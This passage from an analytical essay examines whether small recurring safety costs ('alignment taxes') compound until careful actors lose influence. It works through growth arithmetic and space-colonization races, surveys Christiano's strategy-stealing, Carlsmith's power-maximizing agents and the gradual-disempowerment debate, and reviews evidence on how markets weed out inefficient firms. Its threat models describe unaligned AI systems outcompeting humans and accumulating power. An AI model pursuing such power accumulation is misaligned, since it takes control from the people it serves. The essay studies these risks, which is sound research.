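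Faster progress shortens the lag but increases the loss from each week of it. The two effects cancel exactly, so the overhead compounds only if the developer pays for it with money it would have reinvested.

The extra cost is equivalent to a lag only while prices are falling. In the RAND simulation, the price of computing hardware would stop falling after about 28 years, when it reached a floor of 1% of its 2025 level. From then on, the careful developer pays 10% more than the competitor, however long it waits.

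### How many doublings are left

Growth in resources must also end eventually, which limits how far a growth cost can compound. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts of power, and the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, roughly 19 trillion times as much. Humanity's energy use would match the Sun's entire output after about 44 doublings.

Holden Karnofsky's blog post *This Can't Go On* reports another writer's calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the Sun's whole output within 1,400 years and the output of all the stars in our galaxy within 2,500 years. These periods span about 46 and 82 doublings, respectively.

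The next table shows the results after 44 doublings when the two actors start with equal resources and when the paying actor starts with 99%. Paul Christiano uses the 99% starting point to introduce the strategy-stealing assumption.

| Growth cost | Relative size, starting equal | Final share, starting with 50% | Final share, starting with 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 | 42% | 99% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 18% | 96% |
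| 10% | 0.05 | 5% | 82% |
| One seventh | 0.01 | 1% | 56% |

A 1% growth cost does little harm. Over the competitor's first 44 doublings, it does less damage than a one-year delay in an economy that doubles every two years. With a 10% growth cost, an actor that starts equal loses most of its share over the same period, but one that starts with 99% of the resources still has most of them. The growth cost would have to be about 15% to reduce that actor's share to half within 44 doublings.

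The table slightly overstates the final share of the actor that bears the cost. It was calculated as if the competitor grew by the same factor as the whole economy, but the competitor grows faster. A competitor that starts with only 1% has time for four or five extra doublings before the two actors together use the Sun's whole output. With a 10% cost, these extra doublings reduce the cost-bearing actor's final share from 82% to about 77%.

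The last row shows the 5% developer from the example with depreciation. A 5% overhead paid entirely from reinvested earnings is much worse than a 5% reduction in the growth rate, and the two are easy to confuse.

Counting in doublings avoids guessing how long the growth will take. Forty-four doublings would last about 1,300 years at one every 30 years, 44 years at one a year, and less than four years at one a month. A growth cost does the same total damage at all three rates, but the damage from a six-month delay ranges from negligible at the slowest rate to catastrophic at the fastest.

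An economy measured by value rather than energy might have more doublings left, because people might get more and more value from each unit of energy. Karnofsky puts the upper limit at roughly 250 doublings, since the economy would by then have grown by a factor of more than 10,000 times the number of atoms in the galaxy. After 250 doublings, an actor with a 1% growth cost that started with half the economy would have 15% of it, and one that started with 99% would still have about 95%. A 10% cost would leave either of them with practically nothing.

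Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* responds to readers who objected that creativity could go on improving life without using more material resources. Energy is probably a better measure than value for the contest over what happens to the world's resources, since an actor that gets more enjoyment from the same power station hasn't gained any more of the Sun's energy. Value matters more to a firm that wants revenue, but few firms need to plan for the economy's twentieth doubling, let alone its two-hundredth.

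### When growth is not exponential

All of this assumes a constant growth rate, but economic growth has sped up over thousands of years. Karnofsky discusses a curve that David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted to the history of the world economy. Extended into the future, the curve reaches infinity this century. Infinite growth is impossible, so Karnofsky suggests reading the result as the fastest growth possible until something runs out. He also notes that people still disagree over whether Roodman fitted the right kind of curve.

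A simple equation for accelerating growth is dx/dt = x^2, where x is an actor's resources and starts at 1. An actor that is ten times as large grows at ten times the percentage rate. The solution is x = 1/(1-t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If growth starts at 3% a year, one unit of time is 33 years, and a delay of 0.05 units is 20 months.

If the competitor's size is 1/(1 - t), an actor delayed by 0.05 has size 1/(1.05 - t), so its size relative to the competitor is (1 - t)/(1.05 - t). This ratio is 0.67 at t = 0.9, when the competitor has grown tenfold, and 0.17 at t = 0.99, when the competitor has grown a hundredfold. With steady 3% growth, the same delay would have left the ratio permanently at 0.95.

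A recurring cost that lowers the growth rate by 5% at any given size reduces relative size almost as much as the delay does. The equation becomes dx/dt = 0.95x^2, and relative size is 0.69 at t = 0.9 and 0.17 at t = 0.99. The results are similar because each cost mainly postpones the explosion. The delay moves it from t = 1 to t = 1.05, and the growth cost moves it to about t = 1.053. When growth accelerates like this, it is a serious mistake to assume that an actor can tolerate a delay because it happens only once.

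Growth could also slow down. Suppose technology has stopped improving and a civilization already uses all the energy of its own star. It can then get more only by traveling farther. If its ships spread in every direction at a constant speed, and nobody else is out there, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of time. An actor that leaves D years late has (1-D/t)^3 times as much volume as its competitor, where t is the number of years since the competitor left. For a one-year delay, this ratio is 0.73 after ten years, 0.97 after a hundred, and 0.997 after a thousand, so the delay gradually stops mattering. An actor that leaves at the same time as its competitor but has ships that are 5% slower always has 0.95^3, or 86%, of the competitor's volume.

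| How resources grow | After one delay | With a recurring cost that slows growth |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | Constant loss: 2^(-D/T) | Growing loss: 2^(-cN) |
| Faster than exponentially (dx/dt = x^2) | Growing loss: 0.67, then 0.17 | Growing loss: 0.69, then 0.17 |
| With the cube of time, uncontested | Shrinking loss: (1-D/t)^3 | Constant loss: 0.86 if ships are 5% slower |
| Up to a fixed limit for each actor | The loss disappears when the late actor reaches its limit | The loss disappears when the slower actor reaches its limit |

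The last two rows apply only if each actor has its own space or its own limit. If two actors set out from the same planet at the same speed and whoever arrives first keeps what it finds, the one that leaves a year later finds every star already taken. Similarly, when growth has a limit, a slower actor can't catch up by using the Sun's energy if its competitor has already claimed all of it.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

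In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, applies the idea of accelerating growth to countries. He calls the piece speculative and says most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. He expects it to because AI would let an economy turn output directly into more labor, which would then produce more output.

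If all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. If instead they follow the same accelerating path from different starting points, the largest country pulls away, because the doubling time in the delay formula keeps shrinking while the delay stays fixed. A footnote in the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives the example of a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3% a year. It stays 14 years ahead, but once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

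Trade makes it harder for a single country to do this. If the United States has a quarter of the world economy and the other countries trade with each other, they form the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others without trading with them. Davidson thinks an AI leader might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in US output relative to the rest of the world would give the United States around 70%. The United States and its allies together already have slightly more than half.

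No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would lower output at first. Davidson imagines a threefold drop for everyone. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterward, and if economies were doubling every year or every week, it would recover quickly. It might not even have to break off trade, since a credible threat to do so could win it better terms. But the members of a winning bloc would have to worry that some of them would be excluded later. If 51 of 100 equal people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter them, because a common ideology or a strong government could hold the group together.

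Davidson finds copying a more serious obstacle. The leader has to discover new technology, while the others can buy it, steal it or take it apart. Companies in the leading country would compete to sell AI services abroad, and factories in Germany or elsewhere would use them to build new machines at home. To outgrow the world, the leader would have to forbid many of these profitable sales. Davidson thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies try to leave authoritarian countries behind, or if a small group seizes power. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed, and one argued that machines designed by a superintelligence would mostly be too hard for humans to copy, or obsolete by the time they did. Davidson replied that other countries would have powerful AI as well.

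Copying a competitor should help an actor that delayed for safety more than one with a recurring safety cost. If a country can copy most of what its competitor learned during the delay, a two-year delay may set it back only a few months. An actor whose recurring cost is a safety check can also copy the competitor's newest machines, but it still has to run the check on them.

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world, which depends heavily on how fast its capital doubles. In his example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and has nine months before others catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company ends the nine months with $512 trillion if its capital doubles every month, but only about $1.7 trillion if it doubles once a year. Davidson first guessed that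 capital would double about once a year just after AGI. He later decided that the relevant moment comes after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, when capital could double faster, but he still thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow the world.

Such a lead may be temporary. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, it stops growing and the others catch up, unless it has already taken the resources they need. Davidson says that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries divide up the rest in proportion to their economies when one of them has 90% of world output, that country could keep its 90% permanently. In the accelerating example above, a 20-month delay leaves the late actor with about 14% of the combined resources when its competitor has grown a hundredfold. If they divided up the solar system in that proportion, the late actor's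 share would stay at about 14%, but it could get half if they waited until both had reached the limits of technology.

A country with a tiny share of world output can still have significant influence. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this objection in an exchange that Davidson posted under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He wrote that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but that the United States cannot dominate either country while they have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but answered that such a large economic lead would probably also bring a technological lead, which might eventually let the leader disarm the others.

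## The argument that small recurring costs decide the long run

People who worry about small recurring costs generally assume that, over a long enough period, influence follows resources. They treat cases like North Korea, whose nuclear weapons give it far more influence than its economy would, as exceptions. If they are right, an actor that gives up a little growth every year to keep its AI safe, or to stay true to its values, eventually has almost no say in what happens, however rich it becomes.

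This worry is older than any discussion of alignment taxes. In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), economist Robin Hanson reasoned that if colonists spread from star to star for long enough, the people at the frontier would descend from those who had moved on fastest. Selection would eventually shape their behavior, whatever the first settlers wanted. Philosopher Nick Bostrom made the worry more general in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which described futures in which intelligent life keeps getting more complex while competition gradually eliminates everything people care about. Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) applied similar reasoning to companies and governments, arguing that if competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value, those who refuse fall behind.

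In July 2025, philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk in San Francisco on whether goodness can compete. He suspects that it may be at an inherent disadvantage, but he also lists many ways the argument for this could fail. Splitting the argument into its parts makes them easier to judge.

### Five premises

Hanson, Bostrom, Alexander and Carlsmith each emphasize different things, but an argument that small recurring costs decide the long run needs all of these premises:

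1. Influence grows by reinvestment, so actors can use what they have to get more.
2. The cost lowers an actor's growth rate, and it persists.
3. Some competitors never pay it.
4. The contest lasts long enough for the difference to build up.
5. Nobody stops the competitors that don't pay.

If all five premises are true, we can calculate how the actor's share of the world's resources shrinks. If the doublings also never end, any constant percentage cost, however small, eventually leaves the actor with almost nothing. If one premise is only partly true, the actor may only end up with a smaller share.

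### Influence grows by reinvestment

Chips, money and territory can all help their owners get more of the same, but an advantage in growth at one size may not last at every size. In his 2025 keynote, Millidge gave the example of plankton. There is an enormous variety of plankton, although one perfect species might be expected to displace all the others, since plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive and the ocean looks much the same everywhere.

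Millidge gives several reasons. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be the best at everything. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it. And once a species becomes very common, its rivals and predators gain more from specializing against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

A small growth cost could also stop compounding if the faster competitor's advantage shrinks as its share of the economy rises. Suppose a competitor grows 5% faster than a careful actor while the competitor is small, but this advantage falls to zero as its share nears 80%. The competitor's share then rises toward 80% but no further. The careful actor loses a lot but keeps a fifth of the economy forever.

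I expect something like this in markets, where a dominant company attracts lawsuits, regulators and specialized rivals. But that is less reassuring for any particular actor, because species go extinct in diverse ecosystems too, and the survivors tend to be good at something the others are not. Paying for AI safety won't necessarily give an actor a niche.

### The cost lowers growth and persists

Carlsmith distinguishes two sources of alignment tax: the difficulty of aiming an AI system at whatever values its owners choose, and the content of those values. Suppose a company can easily aim its AI, and its owners want it never to lie to customers. The company still loses every sale that a lie would have won. Alignment research might remove almost all the cost of aiming without reducing these losses.

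Carlsmith also separates work from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children don't have to be good at fighting. Similarly, human workers could become hopelessly uncompetitive while human values remained competitive, as long as capable AI systems worked for people who held those values. He finds this future strange, but it at least shows that losing every job to AI isn't the same as losing all influence.

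The strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano's claim that humans can match the flexible influence of an equally large unaligned AI, implies that good values are not a lasting disadvantage. The name comes from a game theory argument about games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

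Christiano starts with a world where humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1%. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had argued that the humans should expect to end up with 99% of the influence, because they could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI does, all 100 players are in the same position and should expect equal shares.

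The groups may not be able to do whatever the AI does. Wei Dai suggested in the comments on Christiano's post that strategy-stealing was better understood as a goal, something researchers should try to make possible. Christiano answered that he had wanted an assumption he could use when arguing for an alignment method, but he agreed that the goal needed its own name.

The symmetry fails if humans have a disadvantage that the AI doesn't share, and the most obvious one is unsolved alignment. People who can't get a powerful AI to work for them can't copy a strategy that depends on having one. Their growth is slower until somebody solves alignment. A solution would stop further losses, but in an exponentially growing economy it wouldn't restore the share they had already lost.

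Human fragility is another disadvantage. An AI that only wants to make paperclips doesn't need food, and a plague can't kill it. But the cost of looking after people may not grow as fast as the economy. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of GDP. Another commenter objected that letting people live as comfortably as they do today would take closer to 100%. Even starting from 100%, the cost would fall to about 0.1% of GDP if the economy doubled ten times while the population and its standard of living stayed the same.

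A cost that stays fixed in absolute terms does limited damage, even if the actor pays it forever. Suppose that looking after people initially reduces an actor's growth by 10%. After the actor doubles in size, the same amount of money reduces growth by about 5%, and after it doubles again, by about 2.5%. However many times it doubles, these losses add up to no more than about 14% of one doubling, which leaves the actor at roughly 90% of the size it would have reached without the cost. If the cost stayed at 10% of growth, that percentage would keep falling.

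Protecting people from an enemy could be much more expensive than feeding them. If the enemy spends more on weapons as it grows, the defender may have to keep spending more too, and the cost may never become negligible. The cost could be largest early on, when nearly everyone still lives on one planet and depends on the same air.

Scruples about means could also put humans at a disadvantage. Carlsmith's examples include an agent that won't lie or steal competing against one that will. The size of the disadvantage depends on how often the agent has to turn down an advantage. Refusing to steal a competitor's design might set it back a few months once. If the cheapest labor involved suffering, refusing to use it would be a much bigger disadvantage, because the agent would pay more for almost everything it produced. Carlsmith thinks a century or so of success for liberal societies is rather little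 evidence that the most competitive arrangements will also be the most humane.

Humans also may not be able to recognize a good strategy. In the same exchange, Wei Dai argued that people can't copy plans too complex or subtle for them to understand. He accused Christiano of describing an aligned AI's aims narrowly, such as scheduling an appointment, when arguing that it was safe, and much more broadly when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano replied that the AI people actually deployed would learn from an even smarter AI, and its judgments about resources would reflect all the information unaligned systems had about them. If that works, users don't need to understand every plan, but the approach depends heavily on whatever method makes the smarter AI trustworthy.

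A different objection is that patient agents can postpone acting on their values. An agent that loves leisure can work as hard as its most driven competitor for a thousand years and rest later. It loses no growth in the meantime, so competition can't select against its love of leisure. Some writers call this the decoupling of values from competition. Postponement doesn't work for people who want to enjoy themselves while they are alive, although Christiano thinks that their caring less about the distant future gives unaligned AI only a one-time advantage.

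One critic of decoupling, who puts the chance that values and competition remain linked above 30%, points out that even patient agents must make sure their successors and future selves still want the same things. An agent that is happy for any successor to have power avoids this cost, so it can experiment more freely and copy itself more widely. The critic compares this to countries that founded colonies with little thought for their loyalty. The colonies eventually broke away, but some became extremely influential, as did the countries that founded them.

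This is the best candidate I know of for a recurring cost that alignment research wouldn't remove, because it comes back with every new generation of AI, though Greenblatt and others expect such research to make the checks require few resources. One reply is that software can be copied exactly, unlike parents or countries. The critic answers that AI systems will also be able to change their own minds much more radically than people can, which makes it harder to keep their values stable. The critic adds that the societies that police beliefs most strictly haven't become the most powerful, but those societies differ from freer ones in so many other ways that the comparison shows little.

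Checking an exact copy should take little effort. Checking a smarter successor with a new design is harder, so the total burden of checking depends on the number of redesigns, not the number of doublings. If technology eventually stops improving, an actor could complete a few dozen difficult checks and then spread by making exact copies. It would fall somewhat behind its competitors during the redesigns but lose very little afterward. If new environments or enemies kept requiring new designs, the losses would keep compounding.

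### Some competitors never pay

An unaligned AI doesn't have to spend resources on serving humans, but it can still have an alignment problem of its own. An AI that wants paperclips has to make sure that its successors want paperclips too, so it spends resources on checks just as a human-aligned system does. It may also have to protect the paperclips it has already made. A competitor would have a lasting advantage over everyone else only if it cared about very little except getting more power.

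Carlsmith describes beings of roughly this kind, which he calls locusts, although he regretted the label by the end of his talk. They just want to grow and consume as fast as possible, not to use resources for anything else. Such a power-maximizer might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people, or even with paperclips, would refuse to do that.

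Carlsmith thinks coordination can solve some problems of competition but not others. In an arms race, both countries would usually prefer smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. A colonization race like Hanson's is similar if the colonists would all prefer to waste less. The competitors in both races have a reason to make an agreement, and better technology might make agreements easier to enforce. But a power-maximizer doesn't see burning galaxies as a waste, because that is how it gets what it wants. No deal would therefore leave both sides better off in the way that slowing an ordinary race would.

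It isn't clear that anyone will have to compete with a complete power-maximizer. When an audience member pressed him, Carlsmith admitted that he had picked the most troublesome opponent from all possible value systems. A real opponent might have scruples, or fragile creatures to protect. He still sees a pull toward power-maximizing, because an agent that starts to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that values it only as a means. So partial power-maximizers could become more common even if nobody ever built a complete one.

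Millidge is more hopeful, largely because he thinks competition produced many human values. Groups that cooperate can beat individuals who fight one another, and friendship, anger at cheats and ideas of justice help groups keep cooperating. If he is right, a competitor that drops these values will save less than it expects and may also lose allies and trading partners.

According to Millidge, however, such values need agents that are roughly equal in power, have something to gain from one another, remember who cheated them, and can communicate well enough to make agreements. He expects values as we know them to fade if agents can calculate exactly when cheating will benefit them, because much of morality is a set of rules of thumb for agents that can't. These values might also fade if AI systems could merge instead of trading, or read one another's minds so well that nobody could cheat.

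The requirement of roughly equal power worries me most. Competition may well preserve honesty between AI systems that do business with each other every day, but it gives them much less reason to be kind to someone who has nothing to offer. Carlsmith similarly says that competition might reward love and cooperation among equals without doing much for the weak. If humans contribute almost nothing to the economy, they will be among the weak, and an AI that spends resources looking after them could be at a disadvantage even in a society full of cooperative AIs.

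### The contest lasts long enough

Within the solar system, the contest probably can't last more than a few dozen doublings, too few for a 1% growth cost to ruin anyone. After that, actors can keep expanding only by traveling to other stars, and their success depends on how fast they travel and whether they can keep what they find.

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that altruism would slow space colonizers very little. People who want to spread happiness through space can use the same ships as people who want only to spread, and they can claim a star first and decide how to use its energy afterward.

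A rough calculation makes this more plausible. Accelerating a 1,000-ton probe to 99% of the speed of light takes about 5.5 × 10^23 joules at perfect efficiency. The Sun emits that much in less than two thousandths of a second, and enough for a million such probes in about 24 minutes. Real launches would be far less efficient, and the probes would have to slow down on arrival, but an altruist could use thousands of times as much energy and still have nearly all of the Sun's energy left.

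Beyond that speed, the energy needed rises quickly. A probe already traveling at 99% of the speed of light can gain at most about 1% more speed, and reaching 99.99% takes more than 11 times as much energy. This kind of trade might appeal to Carlsmith's power-maximizer. If each side had its own region of empty space to settle, a 1% gain in speed would give it only about 3% more volume.

If both sides want the same places, 1% matters a great deal. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, and a probe traveling at 99.99% of the speed of light would get there about 25,000 years before one traveling at 99%. If whoever arrives first keeps the galaxy or uses up its resources, the slightly slower altruist gets nothing.

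The altruist could make up for lower speed by leaving earlier. With a head start of 100 years, its probes would stay ahead for the first 10,000 light-years or so, which is only a small part of our own galaxy. A head start of 25,000 years would be enough to win the race to Andromeda. So over very long distances, a delay of a few years matters far less than even a tiny difference in speed. Even if Shulman is right that altruists would give up very little speed, they could still lose distant galaxies.

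The contest could also end early if a star is much easier to defend than to capture. Actors would then race to claim unoccupied places, and once none were left, nobody could take much from anyone else. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought this was about 80% likely and estimated that ignoring power-maximizers would lose only around 20% of the future's value in expectation. The same commenter noted that this could go wrong, for instance if the most efficient structures in space were easy targets, or if a small group could set off a chain reaction that destroyed far more than it owned. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare, and it is hard to see what evidence could support a figure like 80%.

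### Nobody stops those who don't pay

Humans who control 99% of the world's resources don't have to match an unaligned AI's growth, because they could use their majority to shut it down, a possibility Christiano also raises. If the AI's only advantage were slightly faster growth, they would have plenty of time, since even growing 10% more slowly would leave them with most resources for dozens of doublings.

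The cost of stopping the AI wouldn't compound if the majority paid for inspectors and soldiers by consuming less. But the majority would have to keep paying for as long as somebody might build an unaligned AI, and each member would be tempted to let the others pay.

An actor stronger than any one of its rivals can still be weaker than all of them together. Millidge expects this to make coalitions important in a world of many AI systems, and he suggests that AIs may be able to monitor one another by reading each other's internal states. If so, agreements among AIs would be much easier to enforce than agreements among governments. But a coalition can protect only what its members want to protect, so a coalition of careless developers might be very good at punishing theft and take no interest in safety.

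Bostrom argued in 2004 that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits helped future beings survive and multiply. Carlsmith lists possible measures, including bans on creating power-maximizers and limits on population growth, space colonization, new technology and military power. He finds them frightening, partly because people who favor such control imagine their own ideal version of it, while the world may get a tyrannical or incompetent one. Control on this scale could also end learning and experiment. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control, at least against power-maximizers.

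Even a world government wouldn't end competition altogether, because its agencies and AI systems could still compete with one another for budgets and influence. If it suppressed that competition too, it might slowly decay. It could also face competition from aliens. An audience member asked Carlsmith what would happen if a civilization that had restrained its own competition met aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that the restrained civilization would lose or have to join a wasteful arms race, but he guesses that life is so rare that there may be nobody to meet.

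In the comments on strategy-stealing, Wei Dai suggested that if humans can't copy the strategies of unaligned AI, it might make more sense to coordinate governments, or to gain a large enough lead to prevent anyone from creating unaligned AI. A lead doesn't change the size of the recurring cost, but it may give the leader time to make others bear it too.

### The dispute over gradual disempowerment

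Some researchers think humans could lose control even without an alignment tax. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how small improvements in AI could undermine human influence over the economy, culture and governments without any sudden takeover. As AI replaces human work and thought, voting and consumer choice give people less control over all three. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, for example, has less reason to care what its citizens want. Decision-makers who insist on keeping humans involved eventually lose their positions to those who don't.

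That last step sounds much like the argument about small recurring costs. In the online discussion of the paper, Greenblatt doubted that the scenario would occur if researchers could align each AI with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. He argued that property owners would have AI systems to manage their property for them, and that those systems could warn them if they were about to lose control. He made his first comment before reading the paper in detail and accepted another reader's complaint about that, but he later defended the point at length.

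A commenter who disagreed with him proposed a simple model. Two teams of humans and AIs compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. One team asks its AI for as much power as possible, while the other asks for as much as possible on the condition that its humans are sure to stay in charge. The commenter predicted that the team without the condition would win, but that its humans would then no longer be in power.

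Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive and whether the second team's loss would happen once or continue. In his own version, one company wants its AI systems to gain power and the other wants its humans to keep it. The second company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If alignment is already solved, its AI can seek power in the same way as the first company's AI while deferring to humans about how to use that power in the long run, so the second company still has an almost 50% chance of winning.

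Greenblatt supposes that, if alignment isn't solved, the second company stops for a month to work on it and has a 50% chance of success. It now needs to start more than a month ahead, which happens in two cases out of six. Combined with the 50% chance of solving alignment, this leaves it a one in six chance, a third of what it had originally. That is a large drop for a one-month stop, but he thinks the company has to stop only once. He says he and the other commenter disagree mainly because the other commenter expects a perpetual alignment tax, while he expects a one-time tax to be enough.

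The model's results change drastically if he is wrong about that. Suppose the company has to stop for a month in each generation of AI and can't make up the time. Ignoring the risk that alignment fails, its chance of being ahead is two in six after one generation, one in six after two, and zero after three, because no company in the model starts more than three months ahead.

Another commenter compared two ways for a company to spend $10,000 a month. It could employ one human for $5,000 and five AI workers for the other $5,000, or ten AI workers. Investors would choose the company with ten. Greenblatt replied that he had never claimed people would keep their jobs, only that some humans could stay in control and cheaply support the rest. He didn't expect most people to find this reassuring. The investors who choose the company with ten AI workers may themselves be human, and their influence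 grows as the company does. So the example is much better evidence that humans will lose their jobs than that human owners will lose control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on a lasting alignment tax, according to its authors. In the comments under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a response by blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of them confirmed that even fully aligned personal AI representatives would not necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favor. An author also wrote in the earlier discussion that the main question was how much it would cost to coordinate. If the cost is low, humanity might be fine, but if it is high, people might knowingly walk into the trap. This version of the argument therefore depends on a coordination tax instead.

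The two sides are closer than this suggests. Co-author David Duvenaud has accepted Greenblatt's point that agents aligned with one person or organization will eventually start working on the problem themselves. He thinks gradual disempowerment may be a subset or an extension of the alignment problem. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another critique, accepts that humans will stop earning wages but finds the argument for economic disempowerment unconvincing as it stands. It takes more seriously a version in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power.

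If humans must approve every important decision to stay in charge, they will always be slower than a competitor whose AI systems can decide in seconds what would take a human meeting hours. Owners who let a trusted AI make the decisions avoid that delay, but they need good grounds for trusting it. The commenter who proposed the two-team model expects high-quality assurance to remain extremely expensive even after alignment is solved. Even if all the systems were safe all along, a careful owner would then grow more slowly than a careless one because the careful owner would keep paying for tests that the careless one skipped.

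## How quickly markets remove less efficient firms

A careful owner who keeps paying for tests is much like a carmaker that uses slightly more steel per car than its rivals. Economists have argued since at least 1950 about whether competition removes such inefficient producers, and they now have decades of data on individual plants. The data suggest that it does, but slowly.

### The classic claim

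In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued that firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever reasoning led to those results. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon the only travelers still moving are on that road, though they knew nothing about it when they chose it. Milton Friedman (1953) drew the stronger conclusion that economists could treat firms as if they maximized their returns, because firms that fell short would tend to lose the resources they needed to stay in business.

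For Alchian, a firm only has to make a profit to survive, which is a weaker condition than Friedman's. It can do this without being very efficient, as long as its actual competitors are no better. He compares this to a race that somebody wins even if all the runners loaf. A safety cost that every developer pays therefore needn't put any of them out of business, and a developer that pays it alone can survive by saving as much elsewhere.

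Survival is also weaker evidence of efficiency than it seems, because a company that has lasted a century may just have been lucky. Alchian illustrates this with an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. According to Alchian, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if their heirs carried on, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. (The standard formula gives about 80 and 8.)

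*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of later theory, describes two ways losses can remove a firm. The firm can use up its past earnings, or investors can stop giving it money. The first works as Friedman expected in a model where prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. The most profitable firms have the most to reinvest, so they eventually dominate. But if prices respond to what firms produce, each firm's profitability depends on how capital is divided among all of them, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones.

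Profit and survival can also conflict. Blume and Easley describe a model in which a firm that tries to maximize the value of its dividends never keeps more than a certain amount of cash, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. By the same logic, a cautious developer with large reserves could outlast a more profitable one.

### How large the gaps are

Plants that make the same product can have very different costs, which suggests that markets don't remove inefficient producers quickly. Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) reviews the evidence on total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of labor, equipment and materials. In the average US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the ratio is more than five to one.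 Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 in eight Danish manufacturing and service industries.

A 5% loss of output is small by comparison. If the logarithm of productivity is normally distributed and the 90th percentile is 1.92 times the 10th, a plant at the 50th percentile that lost 5% of its output would fall to about the 42nd.

Badly managed firms are less productive by a similar amount. Syverson describes a telephone survey of more than 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers scored each firm on 18 management practices without telling the managers they were being scored. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these scores was associated with 3.2% to 7.5% higher productivity. Better-managed firms were also more likely to survive, but many badly managed ones were evidently still in business. The survey doesn't prove that management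 caused the whole difference, since some other advantage could produce both good management and high productivity.

Part of any measured productivity gap is error. In *Productivity Dispersion and Plant Selection in the Ready-Mix Concrete Industry*, Collard-Wexler (2011) first found that concrete plants at the 90th percentile were four times as productive as those at the 10th. Filtering out measurement error reduced the difference to twofold, which is still remarkable because concrete is about as uniform as a product gets.

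### Why inefficient plants last

In Syverson's explanation, efficient producers can't take over the whole market because their costs rise as they expand or because some customers prefer another product. This leaves room for less efficient plants, as long as their productivity stays above some minimum. Owners have also already paid to build their plants, so they will keep running them at levels of productivity too low to have justified building them.

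Collard-Wexler found that 7% of the least productive fifth of concrete plants closed, compared with 3% of the most productive fifth. About 350 plants out of more than 5,000 closed each year, so these are probably annual rates. If so, a plant that stayed in the least productive fifth would have a 50% chance of surviving nearly ten years, and one that stayed in the most productive fifth would have the same chance of surviving almost 23.

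Selection is also slow because few plants keep the same relative productivity for that long. According to Syverson, a producer typically keeps 60% to 80% of its productivity advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next. At those rates, a plant that is 20% below average this year will be only 2% to 7% below average in five years, so its owners have good reason to keep it open and wait for it to improve.

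A developer that adds a check to every answer doesn't have this reason to wait, because it will have to pay for the check again next year. When Collard-Wexler simulated a concrete industry in which plants' productivity never changed, their decisions to close became seven times more responsive to productivity. A 20% cut in the cost of building a plant made entry and exit more common but didn't make closures depend more on productivity. A lasting safety cost could therefore be considerably more dangerous to a developer than an ordinary inefficiency of the same size, which makes the survival of so many inefficient plants less reassuring about such costs.

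### When buyers pay the difference

Most studies measure a plant's output by its revenue because they have no data on quantities. This mixes up productivity and price, since a concrete plant can earn more from the same inputs either by making more concrete or by charging more for it.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, separated the effects of efficiency and demand in industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities. Plants that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so revenue figures understated their advantage. Earlier research had therefore underestimated how much both efficiency and demand affected survival. Syverson's review concludes that markets select on profitability rather than efficiency alone, and that differences in demand are important in explaining which plants survive, even when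 they all make nearly the same product.

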